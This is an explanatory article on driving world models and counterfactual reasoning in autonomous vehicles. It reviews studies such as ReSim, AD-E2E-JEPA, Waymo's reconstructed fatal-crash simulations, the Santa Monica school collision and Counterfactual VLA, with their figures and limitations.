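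To find out whether the model now predicted collisions everywhere, they tested it on 50 safe clips from the dashcam collection and 100 from nuScenes. The dashcam results were:

| Share of videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting 0.5 s before a real collision | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Safe dashcam clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |

On nuScenes, no model exceeded 1%. The retrained model had evidently learned more than that dashcam footage ends in a crash. But many of the safe dashcam clips probably showed nothing close to a conflict, since the researchers cut them from the earliest usable part of each video. A model could do well on these clips by predicting a crash whenever something was close ahead, so near misses would be a harder test.

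Even a low false-collision rate matters when real collisions are rare. Suppose one moment in 10,000 is half a second away from a crash. A model with a false-collision rate of 1% would predict about 100 crashes that don't happen for each real one. The loop reduces this problem, because a false collision changes the decision only if it appears in the forecast for one path and not in the forecasts for the others. Still, the model's crash predictions aren't reliable as probabilities, because two in five of its training clips contained a crash, and crashes are much rarer on real roads.

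A warning half a second before impact is also too late to prevent most collisions. At that point, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 7.5 m from a stationary obstacle, and even if it brakes at once at 8 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The 86% is good evidence that retraining reduced the bias, but a planner needs reliable warnings earlier.

### Choosing between two paths

The researchers next used the predicted videos to make decisions. In 200 scenes from NAVSIM, two driving models, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, each proposed a path. The researchers had picked scenes in which one path scored above 0.9 out of 1 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2, with each model supplying the better path in half of them. For each path, the world model generated a video, and an object detector estimated how close the ego vehicle came to other road users. The score was

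R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C)/12

All four components range from 0 to 1. T increases the longer the car stays at least a metre from others, P measures appropriate progress, and C measures smoothness. S is 1 unless the predicted gap falls to half a metre or less. If that happens after t seconds of the four-second video, S is 0.5 × t/4, so a near-contact after 0.8 s cuts the whole score to a tenth.

The paths chosen using Vista's videos had an average benchmark score of 0.637, compared with 0.783 for the retrained model's videos and 0.959 for perfect choices. Since the worse paths scored between 0 and 0.2, the planner must have chosen the better path in roughly 58–66% of the scenes with Vista and 77–82% with the retrained model. Random choice would give 50%. Retraining helped, but a planner that takes the much worse of two paths in about a fifth of hard cases still needs another safeguard.

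The last test used a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials on a controlled route, two of them with snow on the ground, the researchers pulled the dummy across the van's path while a human drove at low speed. They selected five images from before each crossing and five from during it, which gave 60 decisions about whether to continue or brake. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the driver had done.

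Before the crossing, Vista's videos led to the correct choice in all 30 cases, and the retrained model's videos did so in 27. The retrained model's three errors were all decisions to brake just before the dummy began to cross. During the crossing, the retrained model's videos led to braking in all 30 cases, and Vista's in 9. In one of these scenes, continuing scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 with the retrained model's videos. With Vista's, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59, because the dummy in its forecasts tended to stay the same distance away even as the van drove towards it.

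The retrained model had never seen footage from this van, so its learning carried over to a new camera and a new place. But the test covered one kind of hazard at about 2–4 m/s, and the computer made its choices afterwards from stored images. A detector that recommended braking whenever someone was in the lane ahead might have done as well. Harder cases would include a pedestrian who is about to leave the lane, or one who stands at the kerb and then steps out.

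### Bad driving from a simulator

Accident videos show real crashes, but the researchers had to estimate the car's path from the footage, and the drivers' actions weren't randomized. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) had earlier obtained examples of bad driving by deliberately simulating it in CARLA. They combined about four million clips of real driving from the web and 85,000 from NAVSIM with 88,000 simulated clips. A competent program drove in some of the simulated clips, and in others the program picked the steering and speed at random.

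Random driving is a useful experiment because the driver's actions don't depend on the situation on the road, just as a coin toss in a trial of speed limiters assigns them regardless of who is driving. A human driver who steers towards the edge of the road usually has a reason, such as an obstacle in the lane. The real clips show the model what actual streets look like, but what it learns about crashes and other drivers' reactions is only as realistic as CARLA.

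The mixture helped even with ordinary paths. On recordings from Waymo's public dataset, Yang and colleagues measured how far the motion in each generated video departed from the path given to the model. The average was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for ReSim without the simulated clips and 0.86 with them. Real videos scored 0.58, so part of each figure is measurement error. Dangerous paths had no real videos for comparison, so Yang and colleagues asked people which model's videos were most realistic and which followed the path best. ReSim got the most votes on both.

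They also used ReSim to choose between paths from two planners in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one planner failed and the other succeeded. A second network, which had learned from CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, scored the generated videos. Out of 100, the results were:

| How the path was chosen | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Always the first planner | 47.7 |
| Always the second planner | 47.2 |
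| Vista's forecasts | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated clips | 69.7 |
| ReSim with simulated clips | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Using Vista's forecasts was worse than averaging the two paths, which requires no forecast. ReSim did better than averaging, and about 4 points of its 7-point lead came from the simulated clips.

### Predicting features instead of pictures

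*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts a compact description of the scene without generating a picture, because a planner doesn't need to know what every leaf and shadow will look like in four seconds. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, an approach associated with Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors.

An existing image network converts each camera image into a grid of features. A small additional network then reduces the number of cells to a sixteenth and the amount of numbers in each cell to a quarter. The predictor receives the car's next movement and the features from the last two seconds, and predicts the features half a second later. Repeating this eight times gives a four-second forecast.

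This training can fail if the network that compresses the images gives every image the same features, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. To prevent this, the loss includes an extra term that pushes the features to spread out in a bell curve in every direction.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model without training a driving policy. For each candidate path, the model predicted the features at the end of the four seconds, and the program chose the path whose predicted features were closest to a goal. With 256 candidates, the chosen path ended an average of 4.0 m from where the human driver ended, mostly because it was too long or too short rather than too far to one side. With 8,192 candidates, the average gap fell to 2.8 m. An earlier compact model, LeWM, was off by 14.6 m with 256 candidates.

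The goal in this test was the image the camera recorded four seconds later, which a car on the road would not have when choosing its path. If the human driver stopped for a pedestrian, the goal shows the view from a stopped car, and the program can find the right path by looking for a matching view, without estimating what would happen to the pedestrian if the car did not stop. The test is therefore good evidence that the model can predict where different paths lead, but poor evidence that it can identify which of them are dangerous. With 256 candidates, including the safety criteria lowered the score on the second version of NAVSIM from 84.1 to 67.3 out of 100.

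Other planners predict features of the future rather than images of it. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) predicts features for each candidate path and uses them to refine that path's score. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (2025) predicts an overhead view of the scene, which is faster than predicting images and lets a traffic simulator supply the training targets.

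### Whether prediction is fast enough to steer by

The published computing times differ enormously. The last column shows how far a car travels in that time at 15 m/s:

| What the model predicts | Candidate paths | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video (the retrained Wisconsin model) | 1 | 23.1 s | 347 m |
| Detailed features (JEPA-WM) | 256 | 101 s | 1,515 m |
| Compact features (AD-E2E-JEPA) | 8,192 | 18.2 s | 273 m |
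| Compact features (AD-E2E-JEPA) | 256 | 0.8 s | 12 m |

The video model ran on a workstation graphics processor, and the feature models ran on an A100, a data-centre chip. ReSim is also slow because, like the Wisconsin model, it removes noise step by step.

Even 0.8 s can be too long in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps out 24 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s on a dry road, the car needs 14.1 m to stop. If it first spends 0.8 s comparing paths, it travels another 12 m, so it needs 26.1 m and hits him. To stop in time, it has to start braking within about 0.66 s, including the time it takes to detect him and apply the brakes.

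Comparing fewer candidate paths would take less time. The times that Zhu and colleagues report for 256 to 8,192 paths fit a fixed time of about 0.24 s plus 2.2 milliseconds per path. If this pattern holds for shorter lists, comparing 20 paths would take about 0.28 s, which would be fast enough in this example. But those 20 would have to include a suitable path, and the car's own computer may be slower than an A100.

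Some decisions can wait longer. A car on an open road can stay in its lane for a second while it compares the predicted results of changing lanes, as long as a faster system checks for emergencies. The safe-distance formula could do part of that checking, since it takes only a few multiplications. The emergency system may have to decide in about a thirtieth of a second. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that Wang Liang, Baidu's chief R&D architect, gave this figure for hazards such as a child darting into the road.

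### What companies have disclosed

Waymo has described something close to the full loop. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large AI model, one part of which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Smaller models, trained to reproduce the large one's behaviour, run on board, and a separate layer checks the paths they propose. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that risks a collision. Judging that risk requires some prediction, if only of the kind in the safe-distance formula. Neither post explains how many paths the car considers, or whether it separately predicts how other people would react to each.

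Waymo presents the checking layer as a reason to trust its design over a single network that turns camera images directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on such networks introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

Tesla uses a single network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, said in a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, that it takes in camera video, navigation and other data and outputs the next steering and acceleration. He warned of causal confusion, giving the example of a car that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Tesla also has a world model, which he presented as a tool for testing and training, not as something the car uses before it acts.

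He showed a case that looks like foresight. A car ahead began to spin on a slippery road, and the Tesla slowed down while the other car was still moving out of its path. Shortly afterwards, that car hit a barrier. One video isn't enough to tell whether the Tesla's network made something like a prediction that the car would bounce back, or had learned from many similar recordings that drivers slow down when a car ahead starts to spin.

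Wayve, a British company that also uses an end-to-end driving network, has published several video world models. *GAIA-2* (2025) presents such models as tools for developing, training and evaluating driving systems, and Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the later GAIA-3 lets engineers test "what-if" cases offline. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan says the driving system runs entirely on the vehicle's computer. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, called that computer's limits a design challenge in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. None of this shows whether a Wayve car compares predicted futures as it drives.

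Companies can also compare predicted futures during training, before the car is on the road. They can train a policy by reinforcement learning inside a world model, so that it can later choose good actions immediately, without making predictions on board. This solves the speed problem but not survivorship bias. If pedestrians in the world model vanish whenever the car is about to hit them, the policy never receives a penalty for driving at them and may learn to keep going. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* also moves prediction into training, but its policy learns from human driving data while it drives inside the world model. That policy then ran in a real driver-assistance system.

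## Replaying a recorded drive with a different action

A planner compares predicted futures before the vehicle acts. After the drive, engineers know what actually happened. If the recording shows that a car pulled out of a side street, they can take that as given when they ask what would have happened if the ego vehicle had accelerated. Taking recorded events as given makes the question a counterfactual in the strict sense, but it is hard to decide which of those events would have stayed the same.

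### Fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, asked how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, where the company runs a robotaxi service. Their method follows Pearl's three steps:

1. Abduction: an outside engineering firm worked out how the vehicles had moved before each crash. It used police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, surveillance footage and the vehicles' own data recorders. The engineers didn't know that the work was for Waymo or what it was for.
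2. Action: Waymo replaced one of the human drivers with its software. This is a bigger change than setting a speed to 12 m/s, because the software makes every decision from well before the crash.
3. Prediction: a simulator ran the scene forward, including the limited range and the delays of the car's sensors.

The action step can change whether the cars meet at all. Suppose a speeding driver is 200 m from a junction and travelling at 20 m/s. He arrives after 10 s, just as another car runs a stop sign. Software that kept to the 15 m/s limit would arrive 3.3 s later, and the cars would miss each other. That correctly answers the strict counterfactual question, but it doesn't show how well the software handles danger. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the simulated car so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. In this example, it would start 150 m from the junction.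 The study thus estimates what the software would have done in the same danger, rather than what would have happened on the day.

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017, and 72 of them met the study's criteria. Most of the rest lacked records, happened on unsuitable roads or involved no vehicle that the software could have driven. In some two-car crashes, the software could take either driver's place, so there were 91 simulations:

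| Driver replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move started it | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe ones, another vehicle turned left across its path. The software's braking reduced the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph in one of these, but only from 43 to 35 mph in another.

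Software can avoid many of the crashes in the first row just by reliably following the rules of the road, which makes the perfect score there less impressive. Many of the drivers who started these crashes had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned into a gap that was too small.

The sample also includes only situations in which human drivers failed. Suppose two drivers face the same thousand difficult situations and each crashes in a different ten. Replaying either driver's crashes with the other at the wheel would show the other avoiding all ten, even though both crash equally often. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the software may cause kinds of crash that humans don't, and Waymo uses other methods to look for these.

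### Other drivers who never react

In the simulations with two vehicles, the other driver never braked or swerved to avoid the Waymo car, even if the real driver had tried to avoid the crash. Scanlon and colleagues consider this assumption conservative, because drivers often try to avoid an imminent collision. They also ran each simulation five times and reported the worst result. Where they didn't know when a traffic light had turned amber, they tried a range of timings and again reported the worst result.

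Other simplifications may have helped the software. Police records seldom describe the surrounding traffic, so the simulated streets were mostly empty apart from the vehicles in the crash. On the real streets, other cars may have blocked the view or left no room to swerve.

Each crash also had only one reconstruction. The five runs gave nearly identical results, but they all started from the same estimated speeds and positions, so they tested the software's consistency, not the reconstruction's accuracy. The software avoided some junction collisions by a small margin, and slightly different speeds might have changed the outcome. Simulating many reconstructions that fit the evidence would give a probability for each crash instead of a single verdict, which is what Gerstenberg recommends for courts. Scanlon and colleagues leave this for future work.

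Waymo had an interest in the result, since all six authors worked there and the company tested its own software in its own simulator. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) told the public that the software had avoided or mitigated every crash except those in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. A news report reposted by Safe Home Alabama as *Waymo Simulated Real-World Crashes to Prove Its Self-Driving Cars Can Prevent Deaths* notes that robotaxi companies increasingly use such safety claims to push for favourable legislation.

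Counts of real crashes provide a check that doesn't depend on reconstructions. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. These figures support the claim that the cars crash less often, but they don't show what would have happened in any of the 72 crashes.

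### Comparing the software with an attentive human

Police reported that many of the drivers in the Chandler crashes were impaired, so outperforming them is a weak test of the software. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) later compared the software with NIEON, Waymo's name for a model of a sober human who always has their eyes on the danger. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up, and it then swerves or brakes at up to 8.3 m/s².

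The comparison covered the 16 cases in which Waymo's software had needed to brake or steer urgently:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-human model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

In these cases, an attentive human would apparently have achieved most of the improvement. The software avoided only two more collisions, though its injury risk was lower than the model's in every case.

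The test measures only the emergency reaction because, as Scanlon and colleagues explain, the human model starts at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen before the danger arose. If the software approached a junction more cautiously than most people would, the human model starts with the same advantage. The comparison also can't show whether a careful person would have approached even more slowly.

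### The collision outside a school in Santa Monica

Waymo publicly made a similar comparison after one of its cars struck a nine-year-old girl on 23 January 2026. She had got out of a car queuing near her school in Santa Monica and run into the road from behind an SUV, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) put the car's speed at about 17 mph before it braked and under 6 mph when it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

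Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, thinks this comparison leaves out the most important part of the driver's task. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he points to the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars, which a careful driver would have responded to before the girl appeared. He believes Waymo's claim relies on a model like NIEON, which starts only when the danger becomes visible.

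A rough calculation suggests that the Waymo car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Between the start of braking and the collision, the Waymo car's squared speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253 mph², which is more than the 15² = 225 mph² that a car travelling at 15 mph would have to lose to stop.

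According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the site. The calculation assumes that the girl would have run out when the slower car was as far from her as the actual car was. The Chandler study similarly shifted its cars so that they still met the danger.

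A human who reacted more slowly might have hit the girl harder, and a driver who had slowed down earlier might not have hit her at all. Both claims can be true, because Waymo's comparison changes how quickly the driver reacts, while Koopman's changes how fast the driver approaches. The US road safety regulator is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to that regulator, calls on Waymo in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) to release its video, partly to show what the girl was doing before she came into view. As of March 2026, the NTSB had video from the car and from a school camera but had not yet determined the probable cause.

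### Replaying a drive in a learned simulator

To reconstruct a crash, people have to work out the movements of everyone involved and enter them into a simulator. A learned world model can generate the whole scene instead. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates both camera images and laser-scanner readings. Engineers can use it to replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. In Waymo's example, they can test whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

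Older simulators can also reconstruct a scene from recorded images, for example with 3D Gaussian splatting. They fail if the new route differs too much from the original, because the cameras never recorded what the car would have seen. According to Waymo, its model fills in the missing views and stays realistic. The company has shown examples but no figures for how closely the replays match what would have happened.

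Real drives can't provide such figures, since each contains only one action. The answer also depends on the other driver. In the earlier merging example, 60% of drivers would make room for a merging car. Suppose the car waits instead and the other driver goes past. A courteous driver would also have gone past a waiting car, so the recording doesn't show whether he is courteous, and the chance that he would have made room remains 60%.

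A simulator might show a collision if it keeps this driver on his recorded path, or show him braking if it generates a new path, but neither video would be evidence of what he would have done.

### A car that pulls out of a side street

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* tests world models on questions with known answers. The researchers, from Purdue University and Bosch, limit the predictions to one second, about the time a driver needs to react, so that they don't have to account for other drivers' reactions.

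In a typical case, the ego vehicle approaches a junction and another car pulls out of a side street. The task is to generate the video the camera would have recorded if the ego vehicle had accelerated. The other car would still have pulled out, so the video should show it from a different position. But a world model normally receives only the new path and the images from before the change of action, so its input doesn't show the car pulling out.

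Two formulas express the difference. H is the shared history, F⁺ is the rest of the recording, a′ is the alternative action, and Y is the resulting video. The letter w stands for the state of the world, including whether the other car is about to pull out. The usual method, which the researchers call direct prediction, is

p(Y | H, a′) = Σ p(Y | w, a′) × p(w | H)

and the counterfactual is

p(Y under a′ | H, F⁺) = Σ p(Y | w, a′) × p(w | H, F⁺)

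where both sums run over all possible states w. Only the last factor differs. Suppose that in one of ten scenes with the same history, the waiting car pulls out. A perfect direct prediction would show it doing so in 10% of videos. The counterfactual videos should all show it, because the recording has established that it did.

The model therefore predicts the effect of an intervention, and omitting the car is an error only if someone presents that prediction as a counterfactual. Confounding, as in the merging example, can make the prediction wrong even for an intervention.

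To obtain true counterfactuals, the researchers ran each of 186 scenes three times in the CARLA simulator: once with the original action and the event, once with the alternative action and the same event, and once with the alternative action but no event. Each clip had 1.5 s of shared history followed by 1 s to predict. In the alternatives, the ego vehicle moved at 1.6 or 0.4 times its recorded speed or stood still. Its speed changed instantly, so some clips contain stops that no real car could make.

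The main score measures whether a predicted video is more like the run with the event or the one without it. A standard image network, DINOv2, turns each frame into a list of numbers, so that a program can calculate how similar two frames are. For any video, let Δ be its similarity to the run with the event minus its similarity to the run without it. Then

recovered fraction = (Δ of the prediction − Δ of the run without the event) / (Δ of the run with the event − Δ of the run without the event)

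This is 1 for the true counterfactual, 0 for the run without the event, and 0.5 for a video that is equally similar to both. The researchers tested Vista and another published model, DrivingWorld, first by direct prediction and then with a method that also used the recorded continuation:

| Event | Cases | Vista, direct | Vista, with recording | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with recording |
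|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car pulls out of a side street | 60 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| A car cuts in | 45 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| The car ahead brakes | 81 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All | 186 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Overall, the direct predictions were more like a world in which the event never happened. A second image network, CLIP, gave similar results. The side-street cases are the clearest test because the event first becomes visible after the shared history. The braking cases are the least clear because a car ahead looks larger both when it brakes and when the ego vehicle accelerates towards it.

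### Copying what the camera saw

The improved method requires no retraining. A program estimates how far away each point in the recorded images is, turns the points into a three-dimensional scene, and calculates where they would appear from the car's new position. The world model then fills in whatever the original camera didn't capture, such as the road behind a bus.

Nearly all of the recovery came from the copied points. When the direct prediction only filled the gaps around them, the recovered fraction was already 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld. The remaining steps mainly made the images look better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that direct prediction fails because it lacks information, but it doesn't show that the models can work out counterfactuals once they have that information.

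The researchers also tested whether extra images other than the correct ones would have helped. Frames from half a second earlier lowered the scores to about 0.4, but frames from a different recording with a similar event still scored 0.62 for Vista and 0.64 for DrivingWorld, almost as high as the correct frames. A video that shows the wrong car can therefore still get a high main score. The mismatch does show up in a separate measure of visual difference from the true video, which rose from 0.225 to 0.564 for Vista and from 0.261 to 0.556 for DrivingWorld.

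The method copies everyone else's movements, so it would fail over longer periods. A pedestrian would keep walking even if the car's new behaviour would have made him stop. The test also covered only two models, neither trained on CARLA's images. It did not include Waymo's model, in which engineers can specify what other road users do. They could use this control to reproduce a recorded event, but they would still have to decide how everyone would have reacted to the car's new action.

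The method takes 90–108 s to produce one second of video, which is acceptable for investigating a crash. It can't help the car choose an action, because it needs a recording of what happened next.

### Separating an action from luck

Recorded drives can also help train a driving policy by reinforcement learning. A common method compares the total reward G from an attempt with a baseline b, an estimate of what the policy would normally have achieved. Training makes the chosen actions less likely if G − b is negative and more likely if it is positive, even though a good result may have been luck.

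Suppose changing lanes saves 5 s on a trip, while red lights add anything from 0 to 60 s. If an engineer compares one trip with the lane change and a separate trip without it, the difference has a standard deviation of about 24 s, much larger than the saving. The engineer would need about 600 such pairs to estimate the average saving with a standard error of 1 s. If the lights were the same on both trips and the lane change didn't affect which ones were red, one pair would be enough to measure the 5 s saving.

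*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into training. Its counterfactual world model takes a recording of what happened and predicts what would have happened under other actions. The predicted outcomes serve as the baseline, so luck that affects all the actions equally cancels out.

One way to get such a model is to adapt an ordinary world model that generates images by removing noise. A program runs the model backwards from the image that followed the real action to find the noise that would have produced it. It then changes the action and runs the model forwards from the same noise. These three steps are again abduction, action and prediction.

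The method works best when luck affects all actions similarly. In the lane-change example, it would help less if arriving 5 s earlier often meant catching a green light, because the benefit of the lane change would then depend on luck. Kim and colleagues prove that, with four versions of each episode, their training signal is less noisy than one from independent simulations if the variation due to luck alone is at least 3.8 times the variation in the action's effect. The proof assumes exact counterfactuals.

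They tested the method on simple decision problems and on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under obstacles that arrive at random. Policies trained with an ordinary world model hit 7.9% of obstacles on average, compared with 3.8% for those trained with the counterfactual model. The ordinary model's results varied widely across the fifteen training runs (±14.1 percentage points), so one or two failed runs probably account for much of the difference. This suggests that counterfactuals made training more dependable rather than producing much better players.

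The game is also simpler than traffic because its obstacles arrive regardless of what the dinosaur does, whereas other drivers respond to the car.

*XMind* (2026) makes similar comparisons in simulated driving, for a system based on a language model. From a saved moment, the program tries every available action under the same four traffic conditions. Two simple driving policies then each complete the drive, with each trial lasting 4 s in total. An action counts as recoverable in a given traffic condition if at least one policy avoids a collision. The system learns which actions are recoverable, even if the original drive ended safely.

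A counterfactual can be useful for training without being true of the individual case. Kim and colleagues prove that their method remains correct on average with any causal model that gives the correct probabilities for each action's outcomes, even if the model is wrong about particular episodes. In the earlier trial of random honking, perhaps the horn affected nobody, or perhaps it stopped the sober pedestrians and startled the drunk ones. A policy could learn when to honk equally well from a simulator built on either explanation. But an investigator needs to know which explanation is true to determine whether the horn caused one man to step out.

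## Driving models trained to question their own plans in words

A world model predicts the result of an action as images or features. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can describe the result in words instead, for example "if I keep this speed, I will reach the crossing while the pedestrian is still on it". The model then uses that sentence as an input when it produces its path, so a correct prediction could improve the plan. Several groups have trained models to write such sentences. What the models learn depends a good deal on who or what wrote the training sentences and whether they were checked.

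### From text to path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design behind Alpamayo 1, the model that Panda and colleagues tested by erasing objects from its images. It produces a path in four steps:

1. An encoder turns recent images from several cameras into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. The car's recent motion becomes tokens too.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes a short explanation, one token at a time.
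3. The model continues the same sequence with tokens that stand for a path instead of words.
4. A second network turns these into a smooth path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. It works with acceleration and curvature, so the result is something a car can physically drive.

Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so in symbols the model learns

P(text, path | scene) = P(text | scene) × P(path | scene, text)

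where "scene" stands for the images and the car's motion. The last factor allows the text to influence the path but doesn't force it to, because the network can also work out the path directly from the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that hypothetical premises in the reasoning text do not change the paths in proportion.

Nvidia calls the explanation a "chain of causation". It must link something visible in the scene to a specific decision, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, older training sets often contain vague advice to be cautious or irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather. Some also explain an action by events that happened after it, because the labelling process used the whole clip.

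The explanation covers why the car slows down, but it doesn't have to include what would happen to the cyclist otherwise.

The design improved driving. On difficult cases, its plans were up to 12% more accurate than those of a model that outputs only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. It takes 99 milliseconds, fast enough to run in a car. But because it was compared with a path-only model, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from writing an explanation while driving and how much came from training on the extra labels.

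### A plan, a written check and a second plan

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, object that models like this describe what they are about to do without checking whether it is a good idea. Their own model, developed mainly at Nvidia, is similar in size and design to Alpamayo-R1 but drafts a plan first and can then revise it:

1. It writes a plan for the next 6.4 s as a list of timed labels. These cover speed (accelerate, decelerate, keep speed, wait or reverse), direction (straight, left or right) and lane (keep, or change to the left or right).
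2. It writes either "Action" or "Thinking". After "Action", it goes straight to the path.
3. After "Thinking", it writes a short paragraph about what is wrong with the plan, followed by a corrected list of labels.
4. It generates the path from the latest list.

In one example, the car is stopped at a junction while a pedestrian finishes crossing, and a queue of cars waits beyond. The first plan is to accelerate and then hold that speed from 1.8 s onwards. The written check mentions the pedestrian and a yield sign and recommends slowing down. In the second plan, the car accelerates for 1.5 s, slows between 2.3 and 2.8 s, and joins the queue, much as the human driver did.

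The check is based on the question "If I follow this plan, what would happen?" This is an intervention question, like "What if I brake now?"

### Where the corrections come from

Recordings of human drivers don't contain rejected plans, so Peng and colleagues had to produce some. They took an earlier version of the model, which planned in labels but never checked them, and ran it on the training scenes. In each scene it generated six paths from its own labels and six from labels that matched what the human driver did. Let e₁ be the smallest average distance between the human's path and any of the first six, and e₂ the same for the other six. They kept a scene if

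e₁ > 0.5 m and e₂ < e₁

They kept the scenes where the model drove noticeably differently from the human and where better labels would have helped. This gave about 200,000 examples.

A much larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then wrote the checks. It received the video, the rejected labels and the human driver's labels. It had to explain in at most 80 words why the rejected plan was worse, without revealing that it had seen the human's plan. Each training example consists of the rejected plan, the explanation and the human's plan. The loss excludes the rejected plan so that the driving model doesn't learn to repeat the mistake.

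Nobody tried the rejected plans on a road or in a simulator. An explanation that accelerating would bring the car too close to a pedestrian is a guess by the larger model, which was given the answer it had to justify. If the human slowed down for something the cameras missed, the larger model still had to base its explanation on something visible. Many of the guesses are probably right, since a model of that size was trained on a great deal of text about traffic. But the tests don't check them. They compare the final labels and path with what the human did, so a model could do well by predicting the human's choice and adding a plausible reason.

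### How much the check contributes

Peng and colleagues trained their models on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and tested them open-loop on 73,000 held-out samples. These are the results, leaving out the versions that also received a planned route:

| What the model writes before the path | Path error, best of six | Paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.928 m | 2.44% |
| Labels | 0.841 m | 2.24% |
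| A description of the scene and labels | 0.802 m | 2.06% |
| Labels and an optional check (first round of training) | 0.765 m | 1.91% |
| Labels and an optional check (second round) | 0.765 m | 1.94% |

The headline improvements of 17.6% in path accuracy and 20.5% in collisions compare the last row with the first. Compared with the model that describes the scene before writing its labels, the improvements are about 5% and 6%. A collision here means the planned path crosses another road user's recorded movement within five seconds. Because the movements are recorded, other road users don't react to the car.

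Much of the remaining benefit seems to come from practice on hard scenes. Peng and colleagues trained a model on the selected scenes with the human's labels but without the written checks. Its error was 0.791 m, so it achieved about two thirds of the improvement from 0.841 to 0.765 m.

They also took the first-round model and prevented it from writing checks:

| Checks | Error of the best of six paths | Average error of all six |
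|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.790 m | 1.49 m |
| When the model chooses | 0.765 m | 1.56 m |
| Always | 0.932 m | 2.11 m |

Optional checks improved the best of the six paths but made the average path slightly worse. This could happen if the checks make the paths more varied, since a wider spread is more likely to include one close to the human's. The average may be the more relevant figure, because a car can drive only one path and the best one isn't known in advance.

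The model wrote a check of its plan in 15% of cases after the first round of training and 8% after the second. When it was given a planned route, the rates were 22% and 12%. It wrote checks more often for lane changes, turns and scenes with pedestrians or cyclists, and rarely when it was just following another vehicle. Being selective matters, because a model that had to check every plan did slightly worse than the one that wrote nothing. In that test, the revisions reduced the overlap between the model's labels and the human's from 91% to 86%.

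This is probably because the example checks came from scenes where the first plan was poor, so the model may have learned to change any plan it checks. A version trained on checks for all scenes, including those with good plans, wrote a check in 67% of cases. Its best-path error was only slightly higher than the selective version's (0.681 against 0.671 m, both with a route).

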